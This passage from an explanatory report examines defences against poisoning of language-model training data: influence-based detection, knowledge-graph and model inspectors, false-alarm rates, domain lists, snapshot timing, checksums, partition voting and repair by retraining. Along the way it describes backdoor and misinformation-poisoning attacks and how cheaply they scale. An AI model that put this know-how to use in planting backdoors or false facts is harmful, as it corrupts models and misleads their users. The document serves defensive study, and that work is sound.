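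Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, applied this to nine models that summarise documents. They fine-tuned the models on datasets of up to 30,000 documents with summaries, some of which they altered to reverse the tone or add factual errors, toxic language or social bias. They then scored every example against 1,000 clean documents and kept the 20 percent with the strongest influence as candidates. They checked these for toxic or biased language, and for mismatches in tone or facts between summary and document.

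When 10 percent of the data was poisoned, the first step kept the most influential fifth of the examples as candidates, and these contained 71 to 86 percent of the poison, depending on the model and attack. Of the examples the second step flagged, 86 to 96 percent were poisoned. Thota and Nilizadeh report that the method found 84 to 94 percent of the poison, but this can only mean the poison among the candidates, since the second step examines nothing else. Multiplying the two steps' detection rates gives an overall rate of roughly 60 to 80 percent.

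The reported share of poisoned examples that the method found fell from 90.4 to 73.8 percent when the attacker spread the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence. Training the models in reverse on the flagged examples, a form of unlearning, removed the planted behaviour in about 85 percent of cases.

Two features of this experiment made detection easier than it would be for a flood. Every summary came with the document it was supposed to match, so the researchers had a reference for every fact. The poison was also concentrated in a small dataset, where one example can have a large effect. In a corpus of billions of documents, a flood might work through thousands of pages that each have very little influence.

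Computing time is also a problem. Computing the scores took about three hours for the larger models. If that covered 30,000 examples, scoring the 9.7 billion documents left after Olmo 3's duplicate removal would take 1,000 such processors about 40 days. The developer would also have to train the model first, and so would find the poison only after paying for training.

### Medical misinformation and the knowledge-graph check

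*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) is the best-known study of false facts in pretraining, and it also tested a way to check claims directly. The researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used open training dataset, by inserting AI-generated medical misinformation, according to their university, NYU Langone. Corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

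In one experiment, when vaccine misinformation made up 0.01 percent of the training data, more than 10 percent of the model's answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report. At 0.001 percent, more than 7 percent of answers were harmful. A model with no planted text also makes some medical errors, so the attack's effect is the difference between the two models' error rates.

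Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 in total to generate. The articles would make up 0.001 percent of the training data, or 20 million tokens, an average of 500 per article. The estimate assumes that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, so fewer articles might be enough if success depends more on their number than on their share, as it does for backdoors.

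The poisoned models passed the standard tests of medical knowledge. These tests cover all of medicine, so false answers on a few subjects hardly change the score. A test also cannot reveal a planted claim if none of its questions are about that claim. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark results cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe, and recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation.

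TechSpot reports that neither carefully worded prompts nor instruction tuning repaired the models. This is stronger evidence that false facts can survive post-training than the single Texas example. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that tuning removed most of a planted brand preference at the same poison rate. The false vaccine claims may have survived because the ordinary example conversations used for tuning contain few correct statements about vaccines to displace them, but nobody has compared the two kinds of poison in the same models.

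The researchers' defence used a knowledge graph, a database that stores accepted facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program finds the medical terms in a model's answer and checks whether the graph supports the stated relationship between them. In a simulation, this method caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content in the poisoned models' answers. The program works almost in real time on consumer hardware, and a doctor can see which relationship caused an answer to be flagged.

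The program screened the models' answers, so the 91.9 percent does not show how well it would find false documents in a corpus. It also does not measure how often the program flagged correct statements. A web page would be harder to check than a short medical answer because it can mix many claims with jokes, quotations and opinions. An article debunking a vaccine myth has to state the myth, so a simple lookup could mistake the article for misinformation.

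### When the reference is incomplete

A reference check can also flag true statements as false when the reference does not contain them. Zhang and colleagues built a list of known names from half of the computer programs in The Stack and used it to check names in the other half. The check flagged 61.5 percent of the genuine names as invented.

Limiting the check to a complete reference helped little. A programming language's standard library has a published list of functions, so a program can look up whether a function exists. But 3.4 percent of Poison Fountain's relevant Python documents used a name that doesn't exist in the library, compared with 3.8 percent of real ones. Most of the planted errors misused real functions, which a list of names can't detect.

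The news topics where flooding works best are also the ones that reference databases are most likely to omit. Databases record the capital of France and the approved uses of common drugs, but not whether a village council met last Tuesday or which army holds a hamlet in eastern Ukraine. If a checker accepts every claim it cannot find in the database, it lets the false documents through, but if it rejects all such claims, it also removes the few accurate pages on the subject.

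### Whether better models make better inspectors

A language model can check more than a database can, because it can follow an argument and use general knowledge. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the three researchers who had checked Poison Fountain's output by hand. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

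The correction matters because the humans judged 68.0 percent of the documents defective. A model that called every document defective would agree with them 68 percent of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

| Inspector | Documents called defective | Agreement with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
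| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |

The kappa for agreement among the three humans was 0.92. The figures for Kimi-K2, the best of the six models, imply that it caught about 79 percent of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18 percent of the others.

Several models estimated the overall share of defective documents almost correctly but flagged the wrong ones. Such models might therefore be better at estimating how unreliable a whole website is than at choosing which of its pages to delete. Zhang and colleagues would first have to test them on ordinary websites, though, because a model that flags two thirds of the documents in any collection would produce the same estimate.

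The models did worst on errors that readers can find only by reading the whole document, such as broken logic. They came closer to matching the humans on invented facts and nonexistent functions, which a reader can often recognise from a single sentence. This is encouraging for detecting propaganda, which usually depends on false facts rather than broken logic.

None of the six was among the strongest models available in late 2026, and the researchers used one fixed prompt, so stronger models would probably do better. The chatbots in NPR's August 2026 test debunked most of the foreign propaganda, but they had web search, and many of the claims were well documented.

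More capable models cannot detect every false document by reasoning alone. An inspector model trained before an event has no information about it, and one trained afterwards may have learned the false version from the same flood of documents. Giving the inspector web search avoids both problems for widely reported events, but if only the flooder has written about a subject, the search will return only the flooder's documents.

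### What inspection costs

A rough estimate of the computing cost follows from two rules of thumb. Reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If an inspector with M parameters reads the same text on which a model with N parameters trains, then

inspection cost / training cost = 2M / 6N = M / 3N

For a model with 30 billion parameters, this gives:

| Method | Model that reads the text | Cost relative to training |
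|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or embeddings | 100 million parameters | 0.1% |
| Small inspector | 3 billion parameters | 3% |
| Inspector as large as the trained model | 30 billion parameters | 33% |
| Influence scores | The trained model, including gradients | About 100% |

These figures are for an inspector that only gives a score. Writing out its reasoning would cost more, because the reasoning could easily be longer than a short document. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading a corpus of 6 trillion tokens once would cost $600,000. That is a lot for a university but affordable for a company training a leading model. Some developers already have a model rewrite web pages, which costs at least as much as reading them, so they could add a check for false claims to the same step.

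Inspection takes less compute if a small model checks all the text and a large model checks only what the small one flags. If the small model flags 1 percent of the text, a large model with 30 billion parameters adds only 0.3 percent to the compute used for training. However, the large model cannot catch falsehoods that the small model missed.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose one document in 100,000 is false, and a detector catches 90 percent of false documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 documents it will catch the false one nine times out of ten and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, which makes about 1,100 false alarms for each true find. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

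rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of false documents, r the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of other documents that it wrongly flags. Here the result is 0.09 percent.

In a pool of 9.7 billion documents, the detector would wrongly flag 97 million, too many to review by hand. At one minute each, checking them would take one person about 800 years of full-time work.

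The developer could delete every flagged document, which would lose only 1 percent of the documents and remove 90 percent of the false ones. Olmo 3's example mix already leaves out the bottom 40 percent of pages by quality, so losing a further 1 percent would matter little, provided that the errors are spread evenly. With error rates like Kimi-K2's, the developer would lose 18 percent of the accurate documents, which is harder to accept, especially if other filters have already removed most of the web.

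The detector's errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose it flags pages whose claims it cannot confirm, and so removes half of the million accurate pages in a small language. That is only 0.005 percent of the pool, so the developer might never notice, but the model would lose half of its accurate text in that language. The next flood of false pages there would have fewer accurate pages to compete with.

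Even removing 90 percent of the false documents doesn't always stop an attack. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker facing this detector needs to get about 2,500 past the other filters. This tenfold increase is a serious obstacle for someone posting comments by hand but a minor one for someone with automated websites.

A second detector would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were completely independent, flagging only documents that both detectors identified as false would cut the false alarms from about 1,100 to 12 for each false document caught, but it would catch 81 percent of the false documents instead of 90. Two language models trained on similar text would probably share many errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

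The share of false documents also varies greatly by subject. In the earlier example, 400 Pravda pages and 100 other pages describe a minor incident. The same detector would correctly flag 360 of the Pravda pages and wrongly flag only one of the others. It therefore makes sense to use the most expensive inspection on subjects where a flood is likely, such as wars, elections and vaccines. On a minor incident, though, the detector would have little else to check the 400 pages against, so its error rates would probably be much worse than on the web as a whole.

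## Controlling sources, and repairing a model after the fact

Developers can judge documents by their provenance, the record of where a document came from, who published it and when. For example, a program can check which website published a report about a remote village even if it cannot verify the report itself. Each defence of this kind covers only some of the routes by which false information can enter the training data.

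| Defence | Route it closes | Good data it costs | Evidence that it stops poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of domains | Known sites that a flooder owns | Honest sites listed by mistake | In use against spam, no measurements for flooding |
| Allowlist or licensed data | Every site not on the list | Most of the web | None |
| Removing comments | Planted comments | Useful discussion | Proposal only |
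| Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms | Planted comments | The articles on those pages | Proposal only |
| Comparing a page's snapshots | Text added to existing pages | Honest comments and updates | Proposal only |
| Shuffling or delaying Wikipedia snapshots | Well-timed vandalism | Very recent edits | Estimates from past edits |
| Checksums | Swapped files in datasets distributed as links | Files with harmless changes | In use, blocks the swap completely |
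| Source labels in training | None, but the model might learn less from bad sources | None | Tests of training speed only |

### Blocklists and allowlists

Blocking a known propaganda network takes little work. Olmo 3's pipeline already drops pages from listed spam and adult sites, and a developer could add the Pravda network's 182 domains and subdomains in an afternoon. The corpus would lose almost nothing of value, because those sites only republish existing material.

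A list of unreliable sites can't cover sites that nobody has rated. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) presents an open list that gives 2,672 unreliable domains a credibility score from 0 to 1. The score is based on two older lists, the domain's age and popularity, how often fact-checkers have dealt with it, and security warnings. The list is designed for browser extensions that warn readers, but a developer could use it to filter a corpus. Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covers 33.1 million registered domains, about 12,000 for every entry on the list. A flooder can also replace blocked sites quickly. The LKM agency registered domains for about 70 invented news sites within ten weeks. Distrusting all new domains would catch such sites, but it would also catch every honest new site.

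A blocklist also misses false claims that have spread to sites not on the list, as when another site republishes an RT article or a Wikipedia editor repeats a Pravda story.

An allowlist admits only approved sources, so new sites stay out until somebody vets them. A developer who applied one to everything could lose much of the training data, since web pages supply 76 percent of Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token training mix. A developer could instead apply the list only to subjects that attract floods of false information, such as wars and elections, though nobody seems to have tested this. Approved sources can also carry planted text. The Iranian operators who invented seven journalists placed nearly 100 articles with real outlets.

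Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. But they warn that filters would have to catch nearly all the poisoned data, because a very small amount is enough to create a backdoor. They conclude that monitoring what a deployed agent does is more practical than trying to guarantee clean data.

### Comments and snapshots

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to curation pipelines but have tested none of them. The first is to make the text extractor recognise comments, so that the pipeline can delete them or filter them separately from the article. This would close the route they studied, and little useful text would be lost on news sites and blogs. On forums, though, the users' posts are the content, and Olmo 3's quality classifier was trained using a Reddit forum as a source of good explanations.

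Their second proposal is to flag pages that accept comments without a login, or to give them less weight. Their counts imply that dropping all of these would remove a little under 1 percent of pages, but it would discard whole articles to get rid of a few lines.

The third is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Comment sections normally grow, so most of the flagged text would be legitimate. About a third of the addresses in the August 2026 archive were new to it, so they had no earlier copy to compare. Olmo 3's pipeline currently keeps the latest of several near-copies, which is the opposite of what this proposal requires. Keeping an older one would exclude recent comments, but also recent corrections to the article.

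Website owners could also require a login, limit how fast people can post, or moderate comments. WordPress runs 85.2 percent of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so a change to its default settings could reach much of the web.

Carlini and colleagues estimated how well their two timing defences would protect Wikipedia snapshots. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the export software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could not predict when it would reach a given article, and a false edit made at a random time would be missing from the snapshot for about 90 percent of articles. Delaying each snapshot by a day and then applying trusted moderators' corrections would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 percent. Both defences are weaker for rarely edited articles and for languages with few moderators.

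### Checksums

Cryptographic hashes fully prevent the lapsed-domain attack on image datasets, but only if people check them. Two older face datasets were published with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

A more tolerant hash would accept resized images, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's. Checksums also need a trusted original to compare against, which an ordinary web page doesn't have. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if many different websites carry it. That would stop a lone attacker, but the Pravda network carries the same stories on 97 sites.

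### Labelling sources during training

A developer can keep doubtful pages and put each document's web address in front of its text during training. The model then learns what kind of text appears on each site.

Labeling documents with their web addresses helps ordinary training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality or topic labels did not produce this gain. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), found that quality and topic labels can also speed up training if they are detailed enough. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, scrambled addresses work as well as readable ones, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together.

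None of these results concerns poisoning. The experiment with artificial source tags suggests that labels could help a model discount a site that other sources contradict. But a comment planted on a respected newspaper's page would carry the newspaper's address, and that label might lead the model to give the comment more weight.

### Reliable publishers are leaving the corpus

Many good sources are withdrawing from AI training data while developers look for ways to keep bad ones out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. They matched 3,668 news outlets with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of accuracy and political leaning.

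| Outlets | Share that block OpenAI's GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed | 8.4% |
| Low | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

If accurate and inaccurate outlets each publish 100 pages about an event, blocking at these rates leaves 45 accurate pages and 96 inaccurate ones. The inaccurate share rises from 50 to 68 percent, even though no one has published more false information.

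Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked for an effect in FineWeb. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. The paper also reports much larger increases for partisan sites from before 2023 to after, of 54.6 percent on the left and 43.5 percent on the right, so the size of the shift is uncertain. The researchers do not claim that blocking caused the shift. They trained no models, so they measured a change in the text and not in any model's politics, despite the paper's title.

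They found no decline in the educational quality of the text. The share that a classifier rated as educational rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. Common Crawl's old files also still contain text from sites that now block its crawler. These sites supplied more than 20 percent of the educational text collected before 2024. The loss therefore mainly affects coverage of recent events, where there are already the fewest other accounts to contradict a false story.

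*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) also found a gap between good and bad outlets, though it relies on the same ratings. It compared the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites, 60.0 percent blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23 percent in September 2023. Of the misinformation sites, 9.1 percent did. Popularity may explain part of the difference, because popular sites block crawlers more often whatever they publish.

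Newer counts vary with the choice of sites. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by a press standards body, reports that 41.3 percent of the sites it tracks block Common Crawl. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that 81 percent of top American news sites and 77 percent of top British ones block training crawlers.

AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found in November 2026 that, among the top 10,000 websites of all kinds, 17.8 percent block Common Crawl and 16.8 percent block GPTBot. It first reported about 26 and 25 percent because it counted sites that refused to serve their robots.txt file as blocking all crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had found that 25.2 percent of the top 1,000 sites and 13.4 percent of the top 100,000 blocked GPTBot, and the corrected figure falls between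 the two. Outside the news industry, blocking may therefore have grown little in the past year.

Some publishers now go further and refuse all crawlers except those on a list of their own. Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, has done this since May 2026, according to Deck (2026) in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. About 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites do the same. A robots.txt file is only a request, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Common Crawl's separate news archive has shrunk since mid-2023, and *Infini-News* (2026) suggests that publishers' opt-outs are the likely reason, though it did not check this site by site.

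### Who is most exposed

The Wall Street Journal's list allows three OpenAI crawlers, because its parent company has a licensing deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million. A university team that trains on Common Crawl gets neither the newspaper's articles nor a comparable substitute. DFRLab likewise expects small developers and makers of open models to be harmed most, because they depend more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them rigorously.

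When developers publish their training data and filters, attackers can practise against both, but outsiders can also search the data for planted pages and warn the developers.

Models for smaller languages are also vulnerable. These languages are easier to flood and have fewer outlets that can supply a correction, and developers rely more on Wikipedia for them. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of 35 non-English Wikipedia editions were easier to poison than the English one. A strict allowlist could make these models more vulnerable if the people compiling it know few reliable sites in the language.

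### Limiting the harm without finding the poison

Another approach is to limit the effect of poisoned data that gets through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so a poisoned example can affect only one model.

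Suppose the winning answer gets V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from the first to the second, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore certain to survive m poisoned examples if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2m + 1

If 400 of 500 models answer that Texas is larger than California and 100 answer that it is smaller, the gap is 300 votes. No set of 149 poisoned examples could have changed the majority answer. This guarantee holds whatever the examples contain, and it doesn't require anyone to detect them.

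The guarantee weakens quickly on harder tasks. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples when the task was recognising handwritten digits, but against only nine when it was recognising small colour photographs.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided 50,000 examples of software commands into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small Olmo model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the group of models choose a different command. Answering took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3, although using 500 processors in parallel could remove the delay.

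But all 500 copies came from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. A false claim from the web would already be in every copy. To guard against flooding, a developer would have to divide the pretraining corpus. A guarantee against 250 documents requires at least 501 models that all agree. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among them leaves about 12 billion each, which is what Souly and colleagues used to train their smallest model, with 600 million parameters. A guarantee against the 40,000 Pravda pages would take 80,001 models, each with only enough text to train fewer than 4 million parameters.

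This loss of ability is the main reason the method does not suit large models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) found that in image classification, the amount of data each model needs limits how many models a developer can use without losing accuracy. Training 16 smaller models took 2.9 hours in total, less than the 5.3 hours for one large model, but the 16 models took roughly six to eight times as long to classify the test images. With free text, models that agree on the facts may also word them differently and split the vote.

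A vote among a small group of models might still help, even without a useful guarantee of protection. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of a preference dataset, far more than their formula could guarantee protection against, and a vote among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from as much as 48.9 percent to below 6 percent. In pretraining, splitting the text among 20 models would give each about 12 of 250 backdoor documents, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed even with 100. An attacker might then need thousands of documents instead of hundreds. Nobody has tried this in pretraining, and each model would learn from only a twentieth of the text.

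Wang and Feizi also mention a version that divides the data by date, which protects against attacks that start late or end early. Models trained only on text from before 2022 would be safe from the Pravda network, but they would contain no information about the events it covers.

### Whether retraining is the only repair

Ordinary instruction tuning removed most of a planted brand preference from Graf and colleagues' larger models, even though it was not intended as a repair. The evidence therefore does not support DFRLab's general claim that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

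The claim is closer to the truth for backdoors, which can survive post-training on clean data. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor is gone.

Attempts to repair models trained on false facts have had mixed results. Instruction tuning did not repair the models with planted medical misinformation. Training on true statements corrected the direct answers of Tian and Rizoiu's models, but not always their choices in the game. A developer who tests a repair only with the questions that exposed the problem may therefore overestimate how well it worked.

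Unlearning usually worked for Thota and Nilizadeh, but only on fine-tuned models and after their method had found the poisoned examples. It is unknown whether unlearning would work on a claim spread across thousands of pretraining pages.

Some remedies leave the model unchanged. A program can compare medical answers with a database or stop an agent from running a dangerous command. DFRLab notes that a chatbot's operator can block a propaganda site from search results. Correct search results might also override some of the false information a model learned, but not for people who run the model without search.

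Retraining is the most thorough repair, but it works only if the developer first removes the false text from the corpus. Olmo 3's larger base model took 47 days to train on up to 1,024 processors, or at most about 1.2 million processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that is $2.3 million, and a leading commercial model would cost far more. Developers keep copies of a model from different points in training and could restart from one made before the false text appeared. This would save little in ordinary pretraining, where documents are mixed in random order and some of the false text is likely to appear early, but it could save a great deal if the false text arrived in a later update.

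DFRLab's phrase "permanent compromise" also doesn't account for how often developers replace their models. A company that plans a new base model within months may reasonably patch the old one and clean the data for the next. But people who have downloaded an open model may keep using the old version for years.

### Official guidance and developers' disclosures

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to record where their data came from, verify it with hashes and digital signatures, and watch for malicious changes. The document covers the lapsed-domain and Wikipedia attacks and recommends much the same defences as Carlini and colleagues.

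The advice is most useful for data with a trusted original. A digital signature can prove that a Pravda article came from a Pravda site and has not changed since, but the article is still false. For crawled web pages, which have no trusted curator, the agencies suggest looking for agreement between sources and curating the data carefully. They do not explain how to tell independent agreement from a network of sites that copy one another.

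DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl and similar archives so that developers can filter out known propaganda before training. The audits would cost little, and several developers could share the results.

Leading companies disclose much less about their filtering than the Olmo team does. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions duplicate removal and classification. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists duplicate removal, safety filtering and quality filtering, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes "rigorous filtering" for quality and risk. None of the three documents names the sites the company excludes, reports how much false text its filters miss, or describes testing those filters with planted false documents.
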